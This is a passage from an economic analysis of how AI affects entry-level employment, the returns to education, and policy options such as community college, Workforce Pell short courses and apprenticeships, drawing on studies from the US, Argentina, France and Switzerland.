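Remote work may also have made employers reluctant to hire beginners, who are harder to train and supervise from a distance. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 per cent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–2025. New York Fed researchers attribute 64 per cent of the rise, or about 0.4 of a percentage point, to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. Fairlie and Wu also find some sign of higher unemployment in 2026 in occupations suited to remote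 work.

Economists disagree about whether remote work explains the gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. It explains little of the gap in the ADP data. But Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that the apparent effect of AI became much smaller once they accounted for remote work.

The third explanation is that demand for graduates has been weakening for decades. This fits the flat college premium and the fact that recent graduates lost their advantage in unemployment in 2019. It fits the age pattern less well. If employers simply had less use for educated people, employment of older workers in exposed occupations should have fallen too, but it has grown.

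These explanations are compatible and probably account for different effects. The longer decline left graduates in a weaker position before AI arrived, and slow hiring has made it harder for young people in general to find work. AI is a plausible reason why the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs kept widening into 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the gap it caused.

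### What a planner of schools can infer

As of 2026, employers clearly prefer experienced workers to beginners in occupations exposed to AI. It is less clear that more schooling would help.

Work Shift describes the work of Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser who thinks the evidence on AI and entry-level jobs is inconclusive. She asks whether young people lack the right skills, cannot find the jobs that exist, face too few jobs, or cost employers too much for what they can do at first. Training is an obvious answer to a lack of skills, but it cannot make up for a lack of entry-level jobs.

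The best clue about skills comes from Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, who distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from working with others. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The finding for experienced workers is more robust. The finding for young people is no longer statistically significant after allowing for the share of workers with degrees, so it may only mean that graduate jobs have done badly.

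This gives planners some reason to add supervised practical work to courses. Most people have gained that kind of experience from their jobs. In *Written Testimony of Justin Heck* (2026), Heck, who leads research at Opportunity@Work, estimates that thirteen years of school total about 13,000 hours, while a forty-year career totals about 80,000. According to AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025), the economist Enrique Ide argues that when firms automate entry-level tasks, new workers lose the chance to pick up tacit knowledge. Using a model, Ide projects that automating 30 per cent of these tasks would slow long-run American growth by more than 0.3 percentage points a year. Nobody has shown that colleges could replace the lost experience.

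Planners have little basis for choosing particular occupations. Heck calculates that people without a four-year degree make up 43 per cent of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, so skipping college is not an obvious way to avoid AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find no reliable link between working alongside AI and young people's employment, whether they use Anthropic's data from March 2025 or from later releases, so planners can't simply pick jobs where people use AI that way.

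Any such list would also soon be out of date. The 19 per cent gap in the ADP data opened in three and a half years, less time than a four-year degree takes. A student who started a degree in autumn 2026 will be looking for work in 2030.

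## Could AI devalue the skills that schooling teaches?

The high schools taught skills that no machine of the time could supply. A typewriter made a typist faster but could not compose a letter. AI systems now write letters and computer code, analyse data and prove theorems. A new high school movement might therefore spend a great deal of public money teaching skills that employers can already get cheaply from AI.

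Machines have destroyed the value of hard-won skills before, first those of artisans and later those of clerks. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) explains that before AI, computers needed explicit instructions, so they could not do work that relies on tacit knowledge, such as choosing a patient's treatment or making a persuasive argument. Colleges prepared people for that work. AI learns from examples, so the lack of explicit rules no longer protects that work from automation.

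Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that earlier technologies automated the simpler kinds of mental work and that schools responded by teaching the harder kinds. In Anthropic's data on about 575,000 student conversations with Claude, creating and analysing were the kinds of thinking students handed over most often. If AI can do the harder work too, it is unclear what schools should teach instead.

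The supply and demand formula for the skill premium shows what expanding education would do in that case. Suppose that demand for educated workers relative to others falls by 1 log point a year, that schools and colleges raise the relative supply by 2, and that s, the elasticity of substitution, is 1.6. The premium then changes by

(−1 − 2) / 1.6 ≈ −1.9 log points a year.

About 0.6 points of the fall come from weaker demand and the other 1.25 from the extra schooling. If college graduates start out earning 75 per cent more than high school graduates, their lead shrinks to 20 per cent after twenty years. If the relative supply of college graduates did not grow, their lead would still be 54 per cent.

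Between the wars, employers kept hiring more clerks as the premium fell, but in this example each new class of graduates enters a market where employers want fewer of them. The size of the fall depends heavily on s. If s is about 6, as Bengali and colleagues estimate for recent decades, the premium falls by only half a log point a year. It is still uncertain whether relative demand for graduates is falling at all.

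If AI lowers the return to schooling, families may react before governments do. Barnum writes in Chalkbeat that a lower return would probably reduce demand for what American schools now offer, especially higher education.

### Experiments on AI and skill gaps

The experiment Barnum describes comes from *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), who recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025. The less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of any further degree or course. The more educated group had completed more than half of one, and most had finished it.

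Each person received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a short report with text, a table and a chart, then write a reply proposing a solution. Some, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The best replies earned gift cards worth about $18.

The table shows average scores in standard deviations, counting from the average of less educated people without AI:

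| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |

AI helped both the more educated and the less educated group, but it closed about three quarters of the gap between them. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. On this task, access to a chatbot mattered more than twice as much as the difference in education.

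The experiment has some weaknesses. About a third of the eligible people dropped out, and roughly 13 per cent of those assigned to work without AI seem to have used it anyway, which would make the measured effect of AI too small. Another AI model graded the replies, though its marks agreed closely with those of two economics students who graded a sample.

Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone to say what had caused the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations. But among people who had been given the assistant, the more educated were again ahead, by 0.20 standard deviations. People who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task even if they made little effort. Only those who also worked hard on that task did much better once the AI was gone.

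Cruces and colleagues summarise four earlier studies, which compared people within the same kind of work. All four found larger gains for people who started out weaker or less experienced:

| Who used AI | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more issues resolved an hour | Novice and less skilled agents, by 30–34% |
| 758 management consultants | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | Weaker half, up 43%, against 17% for the stronger half |
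| 444 professionals with degrees, on writing tasks | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, and less time taken | People who wrote less well at first |
| 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

Other studies found the opposite, that AI helped stronger performers more. Among more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to experienced ones, and those early in their careers benefited little. In a university debating competition, AI helped the stronger debaters more. Kenyan entrepreneurs who received AI business advice earned no more on average, because stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. The results may differ because the Argentine exercise supplied all the facts needed to answer it, while a shopkeeper has to judge whether a plausible suggestion suits the shop.

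Even the experiments in which AI narrowed performance gaps provide little evidence about wages. Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments give everyone the same task, whereas people with different levels of education usually do different jobs. AI could make a well-paid analyst far more productive and do nothing for a cleaner. An experiment that gives workers an AI tool also can't show whether an employer would have hired them.

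The experiments show that AI can substitute for part of what education adds to a person's work. Whether that lowers graduates' pay depends on which parts of their jobs AI replaces.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two jobs that computers changed a great deal. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Stock and inventory clerks checked goods, kept records and computed prices. Both did a lot of routine work that software could take over, but the results were very different:

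| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks: real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks: number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks: real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to expertise, meaning the knowledge that a job's tasks require and most workers lack. In their model, every job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines do not. Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with problems that needed training to solve. Fewer people qualified, and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, software and scanners took over the harder tasks of tracking and pricing. Almost anyone could do the counting and stacking that remained, so more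 people entered the job and pay fell.

To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018, using language software to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field such as engineering or plumbing. *Beyond Job Displacement* reports that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent and its employment fell.

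Accounting clerks' employment may have fallen simply because software let each clerk do much more, so employers needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible, though their model assumes that demand for an occupation's output grows enough to prevent such job losses.

Their findings pose a problem for mass education. The high schools prepared people for office jobs that paid well and were growing in number. In Autor and Thompson's data, an occupation that comes to need more expertise tends to pay better but employ fewer people, while one that comes to need less tends to pay worse but employ more. A course for accounting clerks might have served its graduates well after 1980, but the occupation could not have employed a large share of a generation.

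The same software can also raise the value of one worker's skills and lower the value of another's. Autor and Thompson give the example of AI that writes code. It frees senior engineers from routine coding so they have more time for design, but it also does the most expert part of a junior engineer's job, which is writing working code. Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower junior engineers' pay but possibly raise their numbers, because people who know what they want to build could enter the field without deep technical skill.

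Some early evidence supports the prediction about pay. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Wages rose in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks, such as a personnel officer's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialised ones. The increase was slight in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

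The evidence so far goes against the prediction of more jobs. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, find that American vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has also fallen, with little change in base pay, whereas the theory suggests lower pay and more jobs. Wages may be slow to adjust. AI may also have taken over so many of junior developers' tasks that firms have little work left for them, which would fit Autor and Thompson's finding that occupations that lose tasks tend to shrink.

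### Teaching a skill as it loses value

AI may also make a skill both easier to teach and less useful. For example, an AI tutor can help a student learn to program, while AI coding tools reduce the need for beginner programmers. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a school planner who sees only the benefit for teaching.

The planner divides students' time between two skills. Skill A is routine mental work such as basic coding. Skill B is something like negotiation or critical thinking. If students spend t of their T hours on A, a planner who ignores AI's effect on wages chooses t to maximise

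p_A × f_A(t, K) + p_B × f_B(T − t, K)

where K is the amount of AI in use, f_A and f_B are how much of each skill students learn, and p_A and p_B are what the two skills paid before AI spread. An informed planner uses the wages that students will actually earn, which change with K.

Peterson assumes that AI helps with teaching A more than B, that it lowers the wage for A but not for B, and that the loss in wages outweighs the gain in teaching. Under these assumptions, as AI spreads, the first planner keeps adding hours of A while the informed planner keeps cutting them, so the gap between them always grows.

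A simple example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose that students have 30 hours a week, that their learning rises with the square root of the time they spend, and that both planners initially give each skill 15 hours. AI then makes teaching A 20 per cent more effective and cuts the wage for A by 40 per cent. The first planner raises A to about 17.7 hours a week, while the informed planner cuts it to 10.2. If the wage had fallen by only 10 per cent, the informed planner would have raised A to about 16.2 hours. A school can therefore be right to teach more of a skill whose wage is falling, if teaching it has become effective enough to outweigh the fall.

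The growing gap follows almost directly from Peterson's assumptions. The assumption that most needs evidence is that AI is best at teaching the same skills it replaces at work. Peterson tested it with a small pilot survey in which twenty educators each rated how much AI would improve the teaching of eight skills, drawn at random from a list of 194. Peterson then used a language model to rank the skills by how easily AI could replace them at work over the next five to ten years.

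For the 90 skills that the educators rated, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.377. Ignoring ties, this means that about 69 per cent of pairs of skills appeared in the same order in both, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Skills with clear procedures and checkable answers tended to rank high on both. The educators also expected AI to be less useful for teaching qualities such as perseverance.

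Peterson acknowledges that this evidence is thin. Most skills had only one or two ratings, and the educators who gave them were not a representative sample. The survey compares educators' expectations with a language model's guesses, and does not measure learning or wages. Real planners are probably better informed than the one in the model, since few school officials in 2026 can be unaware that AI writes code. They could make the opposite mistake and drop a subject too soon.

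Peterson also considers a case in which AI changes the value of a skill differently at each level. Basic coding might become more useful because AI can do the rest, and advanced coding might stay valuable, while intermediate coding loses most of its value. A school that moved all its students from beginner to intermediate level would then leave them worse prepared for work, even though they had learned more.

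### Losing the practice that makes an expert

If AI does the simple work, people might need to be experts before they are worth hiring, but most people become experts by doing simple work first. A law firm that uses AI to draft its memos may save money now but be short of good lawyers in twenty years.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, derives the estimate of slower growth from a model in which people spend twenty years as novices and twenty as experts. Novices do routine tasks for low pay and learn by watching the experts they work with, so they learn less when machines do more of those tasks. In Ide's main version, the loss in annual growth, in percentage points, is

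100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x²)^(1/40)]

Here g is the normal growth rate of 2 per cent, a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on this kind of knowledge, which Ide puts at 65 per cent. Automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by only about 0.05 percentage points. If machines take over 30 per cent, output is around 7 per cent higher after ten years than it would have been otherwise, but almost 20 per cent lower after a century.

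Ide's calculation, which is not offered as a forecast, assumes that firms use AI only to replace novices. It leaves out any new junior jobs or discoveries that AI might bring, and assumes that what experts know today will still be worth knowing. AI could partly make up for the lost practice by providing knowledge that people once had to learn from an experienced colleague, though novices would then have less reason to learn it.

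AI can remove practice from school as well. Fan reviews a trial with about a thousand high school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more practice problems, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. Students who used a version that gave hints and withheld solutions improved even more in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse. In a different experiment, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. People who had asked the assistant to explain things gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

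Schools can use AI without harming learning if they are careful how they use it. It is harder to replace the practice that novices lose at work. Autor and Thompson are fairly optimistic about this, because medicine already trains novices in residencies and aviation uses flight simulators. They expect other fields to build something similar if experts become scarce enough.

### What general schooling might still be worth

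The usual reply to this objection is that somebody has to tell AI what to do and notice when it is wrong, and educated people should be better at both. In the Argentine experiment, more educated people did write more detailed requests and organise their work with the assistant better. But with AI they were only 0.14 standard deviations ahead of less educated people, a quarter of their lead without it.

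*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) also finds that skill in using AI matters, but that ordinary measures of education do not capture it. People studied a technical subject on their own, with either traditional materials or a language model. How much AI helped depended on how well they could get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them, not on their grades or what they already knew. People who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts made the results more even, which suggests that teaching can help.

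This advantage may not last. Autor and Thompson recall that teams of people and computers briefly played chess and Go better than either did alone, until the computers improved and human help stopped being useful. They think the same may now be happening in customer service.

Autor is more hopeful, arguing that AI could let people with moderate training do work now reserved for experts. A nurse practitioner with a good diagnostic system might treat patients who now have to see a doctor. The training still matters. Autor compares AI to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but can injure an amateur. He thinks AI could open expert work to more people if it is used well, but he does not predict that this will happen.

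In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) estimate a model in which AI can help with tasks, take them over or simplify them. In their model, AI raises average wages and narrows wage inequality whether it progresses slowly or quickly, mainly because simpler tasks let less skilled workers compete for jobs they could not do before. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, are less sure that inequality will fall. In their model, lower barriers to entry reduce pay in expert occupations while higher productivity raises it. Lichtinger reports that the productivity gains they predict tend to widen pay gaps.

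If Autor and Althoff and Reichardt are right, the skill premium will probably fall, which would help people without much education but is also what the objection to more schooling predicts. If nurse practitioners can do a doctor's work, there is good reason to train more of them, but less reason for somebody to spend ten years becoming a doctor. This reply therefore supports giving many people a sound basic training more than it supports sending everyone to school for longer.

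New kinds of work could also create demand for skills that AI lacks. Autor and Thompson report that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Such work usually pays more because few people can do it yet, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* Public spending can help create it, as building factories during the Second World War seems to have done. New work would favour general schooling, for the reason Goldin gives. But new jobs rarely go to the people who lost the old ones, and Autor and Thompson also warn that the new work may arrive too slowly to make up for the losses.

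Schooling has value apart from wages. Peterson cites research that links it to better health, more stable families and greater trust in other people. But some of these benefits may come from the higher incomes that schooling has brought, and would shrink if those incomes fell. It may also be harder to persuade taxpayers to fund schooling for these benefits than for the practical gains that supporters of high schools promised.

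### If AI could do most work

Employers still need people for much of their work. Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which AI can do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person. Human labour would then no longer be scarce, though land, status and exclusive experiences still would be. Workers now receive about 60 per cent of the value that rich economies produce, and most people have little to sell besides their labour.

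The skill premium would be a poor guide in that situation. An employer would not pay a person more than it costs to have AI do the same work. Suppose AI could do an hour of an analyst's work for $2 and an hour of a filing clerk's work for $1. If people had to match those prices, analysts would still earn 100 per cent more than clerks, a larger premium than American graduates earn today. But the difference over a 2,000-hour working year would be only $2,000, which would not repay several years of study.

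Most of the economic replies fail in this case. Checking AI's work would pay only while people caught mistakes that other AI systems missed. Moderate training would not help a nurse practitioner compete with a system that could work without a nurse or a doctor. New kinds of work would appear, but AI could do those too. Some jobs, such as musician or carer, might remain because customers want a person to do them, but nobody knows how many people those jobs could support or whether they would require much schooling.

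The civic and personal reasons for schooling would remain, and the civic ones might matter more. People would still have to decide which problems AI should work on and who should own the proceeds. Autor and Thompson fear that democracy might not last long if most citizens lived on payments from others and were not seen as contributing anything. They suggest giving everyone a share of productive capital from birth, so that people have an income and a stake in the economy even without a job. Education could help people use their power and free time well, but it could not replace the income.

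Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. That is a problem for school planners, because a child who started kindergarten in autumn 2026 will finish high school in 2039. Very low wages would also upset the bargain between generations that helped pay for the high schools, since the money to support older taxpayers would have to come from whoever owned the machines.

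## Would more college, short courses or apprenticeships do the work that high schools did?

In *Why High Schools Are the Linchpin*, Kvaal (2026) calls high school "the last universally required educational experience" in the United States. A new movement on the scale of the high school movement would make some further stage of education nearly as common for people starting their careers. The obvious candidates are four-year college, community college, short occupational courses and apprenticeship.

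*Workforce Development in the US* (Holzer 2025, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2026) reviews the evidence on most of these routes. About half of American adults already have at least an associate degree, which normally takes two years. That is roughly the share of young people who finished high school in 1940. A new movement would mostly have to reach the other half, and many of them leave high school poorly prepared for more study. Kvaal reports that nearly half of high school seniors cannot apply percentages to a real-world problem.

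The table combines Holzer's estimates with rounded national figures for degree tuition, bachelor's completion and apprenticeship:

| | Usual length | Tuition | Share who finish | Estimated gain in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 4 years | about $12,000 a year at a public university | about 60% | about 60% over high school graduates |
| Associate degree | 2 years | about $4,000 a year | about 40% | 20–25% over students who left early |
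| Certificate | a few weeks to 2 years | $2,000–3,000 for a year-long course | about 60% | 5–8% over students who left early |
| Registered apprenticeship | 1–6 years | little or none, and the apprentice earns a wage | well under half | 27–40% over similar workers |

The gains are hard to compare with each other, because each row measures them against a different group of people.

### Four-year college

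As with the Iowa high school figures, part of the 60 per cent gain probably reflects who goes to college. In 2014 the economist Seth Zimmerman avoided this problem by comparing Florida students whose grades were just above or just below the cutoff for admission to a state university. The two groups were almost identical, but those just above the cutoff later earned about 22 per cent more, even though many of those just below it went to community college.

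This is good evidence that some people who narrowly miss out on a university place would benefit from one. It also fits Katz's complaint that the United States expanded college mostly at less selective institutions. But Zimmerman's students started work long before ChatGPT was released. *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) cites research by Census Bureau economists which found that, after the release, graduates in the tenth of college majors most exposed to AI became less likely to find a first job. A government adding university places would have to choose the subjects several years before the students look for work.

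### Community college

Community colleges are more like the old high schools. They admit almost anyone with a high school diploma and teach academic and occupational courses in the same place.

Holzer sets out how the gain from enrolling depends on the chance of finishing:

expected gain = P × N + C

Here P is the probability of finishing, N is how much more people with the credential earn than students who left early, and C is how much more students who left early earn than people who never enrolled. Students who leave early have completed, on average, 20 of the 60 credits that an associate degree usually takes. Holzer's figures imply that they earn 8 to 10 per cent more than people who never enrolled. If P is 0.4, N is 22.5 per cent and C is 9 per cent, the expected gain is 18 per cent.

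That may be too high. Cellini and Turner, whose work Holzer reviews, compared students with people who did not enrol and found gains of 10 to 15 per cent at community colleges. They found essentially none at for-profit colleges, which charge much more.

The figure for N comes from eight studies, each of a different state, that tracked students' earnings before and after college. This method controls for student traits that stay the same, such as ability. It works less well for young people, because a teenager's pay from a summer job is a poor predictor of what they would have earned at thirty without college.

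Each community college credit adds about 0.4 to 0.5 per cent to earnings, even for students who never finish a degree. A full year of 30 credits would therefore add 12 to 15 per cent, at least as much as a year of high school added in Iowa in 1915. That return seems high enough to justify a large expansion of community college, but most students who start an associate degree do not finish it.

The gain in earnings also depends heavily on the subject studied. In Florida, Backes and colleagues found that associate degrees in occupational fields paid better than those in the liberal arts. Liberal arts degrees brought little or no gain to students who did not go on to a four-year college. In Kentucky, Jepsen and colleagues found that an associate degree raised earnings by 24 per cent for men and 56 per cent for women, who more often study health care.

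### Free community college

Tennessee began to cover community college tuition for new high school graduates in 2015, and Oregon did so a year later. Both states mainly pay the tuition that a student's other grants don't cover. The poorest students gain little, because federal Pell grants often cover their tuition already.

The education researcher Oded Gurantz found that Oregon's programme raised enrolment at two-year colleges by four to five percentage points. The increase among the first eligible students came from people who would otherwise have gone to four-year colleges. The programme did not raise overall college enrolment until the following year.

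Free tuition does less to help students finish. According to Holzer, students tend to drop out because they are poorly prepared, work full time, get too little guidance or switch between programmes. Many also fail a placement test and have to take remedial classes, which discourages them.

Under the formula, the expected gain from enrolling would rise from 18 to 22.5 per cent if the share of students who finish rose from 40 to 60 per cent. For someone who would otherwise earn $35,000, that is about $1,600 more a year. After a little over five years, the extra earnings would exceed the $8,000 that free tuition saves on a whole associate degree.

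Before a town opened a free high school, its teenagers often had no local high school, and the alternative was an expensive academy. Community colleges are already cheap and open to nearly everyone. A student who studies instead of taking a full-time job at $30,000 a year gives up wages worth more than seven times the tuition. Many students avoid that loss by working while they study, which makes them less likely to finish.

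Colleges can also raise completion in other ways. P-Tech, a programme that began in New York with IBM as a partner, takes students from ninth grade through to an associate degree. In a randomised trial, it raised the share who earned an occupational associate degree within seven years of starting high school by 5 percentage points. The gain was largest for young men.

High schools can also offer college courses. According to Kvaal, about 2.8 million teenagers now take college courses before they finish high school, over three times as many as ten years earlier. This is perhaps the closest modern equivalent to the high school movement, because students can start college before they have to choose between studying and a full-time job. Kvaal says these courses lead to more college degrees, but students from richer families benefit more, and some students take courses in subjects they don't plan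 to pursue.

Better teaching might help students who arrive unprepared. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites a review of school tutoring programmes in which human tutors raised learning by about 0.37 standard deviations. Tutoring is expensive, but AI tutors could make it much cheaper. Good educational software has produced gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in trials, though some programs had little or no effect. Even where test scores improve, more people may not finish college.

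### Short courses and Workforce Pell

Short courses take less of students' time, and colleges can change them quickly. Courses without academic credit are especially easy to set up when a local employer needs something new, because they involve less faculty and administrative oversight.

Short courses have smaller and more varied effects on earnings than degrees do. In Kentucky, certificates that took less than a year raised earnings by 5 per cent for men and 7 per cent for women. In California, Stevens and colleagues found a gain of about 13 per cent for courses of under six months. Holzer is not sure why the states differ, but Californians may have more often taken short courses for better-paid occupations. Pay varies even within health care, where certificates for some technicians pay well but those for nursing assistants pay little.

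Much less is known about courses without academic credit. Xu and colleagues studied one such programme in Virginia and found that students who earned an industry-recognised credential gained about 10 per cent over those who enrolled but did not earn one.

Pell grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, used to require a course of at least 15 weeks or 600 hours. The budget law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, reduced this to 8 weeks or 150 hours. The new grants are called Workforce Pell, and the law set 1 July 2026 as their start date. To qualify, a course has to meet several conditions:

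- The state's governor must find that it prepares people for high-skill, high-wage or in-demand work.
- Its credential must count towards a longer certificate or degree.
- At least 70 per cent of students must finish within one and a half times the normal length, and at least 70 per cent must have a job 180 days after finishing.
- Its tuition must not exceed its graduates' "value-added earnings", which the law defines as their median earnings, adjusted for local prices, minus 150 per cent of the poverty line for a single person.

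The completion test is fairly strict, since certificate programmes have an average completion rate of about 60 per cent, though shorter ones tend to do better. Colleges could pass it by turning away applicants who look likely to drop out, whereas the old high schools let in nearly everyone.

A course can pass the earnings test without raising its graduates' earnings. One and a half times the poverty line is roughly $24,000, about what a full-time job at $12 an hour pays. A course whose graduates earn $30,000 could charge up to the difference, about $6,000, even if they would have earned just as much without taking it. A better test would compare graduates with similar people who did not take the course.

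By December 2026, the first Workforce Pell students had been eligible for only five months, too short a time to show whether the courses raised their pay. The main attraction of short courses as a response to AI is that a student loses only a few months if the skill becomes obsolete. But a 150-hour course leaves little time for general skills that would help the student move to other work.

### General skills or one occupation

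In Goldin's model, general schooling is the better choice when technology is likely to change. More recent evidence mostly supports this, but it also shows that general schooling is a disadvantage early in a career.

The economist Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared people with general and vocational education in eleven countries. Young people with vocational education were more likely to have a job than those with general education, but older people with vocational education were less likely to have one. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems. A likely reason is that job-specific skills go out of date. Because they compared people of different ages at one time, some of the difference could be between generations.

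David Deming and Kadeem Noray found something similar among college graduates. Those who studied fast-changing technical subjects, such as computer science and engineering, started with a large pay advantage that shrank over the next decade, as employers kept asking for new skills that younger graduates had already learned. Holzer, in *Can Workforce Development Help Us Reach Full Employment*, cites their finding that the returns to liberal arts degrees often overtake those to science and engineering degrees. This is less true below the bachelor's level, where liberal arts associate degrees have poor returns.

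If AI makes job skills change faster, the advantages of occupational training should fade sooner, which strengthens the case for general schooling. But young people's biggest problem so far has been getting a first job, and occupational training helps most with that. Neither argument clearly outweighs the other, so a sensible compromise would be to combine training for a particular job with a broad education, much as high school students in the 1920s took typing alongside English and mathematics.

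### Apprenticeship

Apprenticeships have the advantage over college of paying people a wage while they learn and giving them supervised practice, which AI may be making scarcer. But the United States has about 700,000 registered apprentices, or 0.3 per cent of the population by Holzer's figures, compared with 2.6 per cent in Britain and almost 3 per cent in Australia.

American studies find that apprentices earn about 27 to 40 per cent more than similar workers who did not do an apprenticeship. One of these studies, covering ten states, found that the gains lasted at least nine years. But no one has run a randomised trial. Employers choose their apprentices and probably pick people who would have done well anyway. Comparing apprentices with people of the same age and work history does not fully correct for this.

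Apprenticeship also depends on employers more than high school did. A town could open a high school by voting for a tax, but it cannot make firms take on sixteen-year-olds as apprentices. Some American states pay firms to take on apprentices. South Carolina, for example, offers a tax credit of $1,000 to $4,000 for each one. There is little rigorous evidence on whether such incentives work.

France shows that a government can expand apprenticeship quickly. A 2018 law simplified the rules and unified the payments to employers, according to an account of the French system written for the EU's vocational training agency (Pigaeud, 2026). Employers and apprentices signed 879,000 new contracts in 2024, up from 306,000 in 2017 (Barde, Gantois and colleagues, 2025, *The Outcomes and Objectives of Apprenticeships in France*). By the end of 2024 more than a million people were in apprenticeships. France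 has about 68 million people, so a programme of the same relative size in the United States would have around 5 million apprentices, seven times as many as now.

That growth was expensive. The French social affairs inspectorate's spending review, IGAS (2026), puts public spending on apprenticeship and other vocational training at €32 billion in 2022, up 51 per cent, or almost €11 billion, from 2020. The total overstates the cost of apprenticeship because it includes training for people who are not apprentices. Firms paid only 30 per cent of what France spent on apprenticeships.

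It is less clear what France got for the money. Much of the growth was in higher education, where many of the apprentices might have studied for a similar qualification anyway. France Stratégie's *Comité d'évaluation du plan France Relance* (2024), an evaluation of France's pandemic recovery plan, compared apprentices on courses up to the level of a two-year technical diploma with people who took similar courses at vocational schools. The apprentices were more likely to have a job 6 to 18 months later, but half the gap was due to differences between the two groups. The evaluators judged the true effect of apprenticeship hard to establish.

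The expansion may still have helped some young people into courses they could not otherwise have afforded. Children of manual and lower-level office workers make up a larger share of apprentices in higher education than of other students, according to IGAS's *Apprenticeship in higher education*. The difference varies between courses and is greatest in engineering and business schools.

### Whether employers will keep training people

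A large apprenticeship programme would fail if AI gave firms less reason to train anyone. Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, studied this in Switzerland, where apprenticeship is a normal route into work. They presented scenarios of future automation to recruiters at more than 2,800 firms, covering over 100 occupations, and asked how it would affect the number of training places. The scenarios varied in how many of an occupation's tasks machines would take over and how soon.

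Recruiters planned to cut training places, with larger cuts when automation would come sooner or cover more tasks. The planned cuts were also larger at big firms and in routine or AI-exposed occupations.

Gschwendt and Schilter then separated two reasons for the cuts. A firm might train fewer people because it expects to need fewer specialists, or it might still need specialists but stop training them, perhaps hoping to hire them from elsewhere. The second reason accounted for less than a third of the average cut, but a much larger share where automation was intensive.

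A public subsidy can correct the second problem, which would otherwise leave society short of specialists. But paying firms to train people for jobs that the firms expect to disappear would mostly waste money and the apprentices' time. If the Swiss recruiters are right about their own needs, most of the planned cuts are to training for such jobs.

These answers are about imagined situations, and firms may behave differently in real ones. In Germany, firms that adopted AI between 2019 and 2023 took on more apprentices, according to LMU's *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training* (2025). Most of that period was before ChatGPT, when AI could do far less of a trainee's work. But in Switzerland, the share of job adverts for entry-level roles was 32 per cent lower in 2025 than the average for 2019 to 2022, according to Reuters' *Fewer job offers for junior roles due to AI, Swiss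 study shows* (2026), though the comparison does not show how much of the fall AI caused.

Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2025), in *This time it's different*, found that after ChatGPT's release young people in Switzerland searched less for apprenticeships in occupations exposed to AI. The number of contracts did not fall, but the quality of applicants did. A government might therefore end up paying for apprenticeships that able teenagers avoid.

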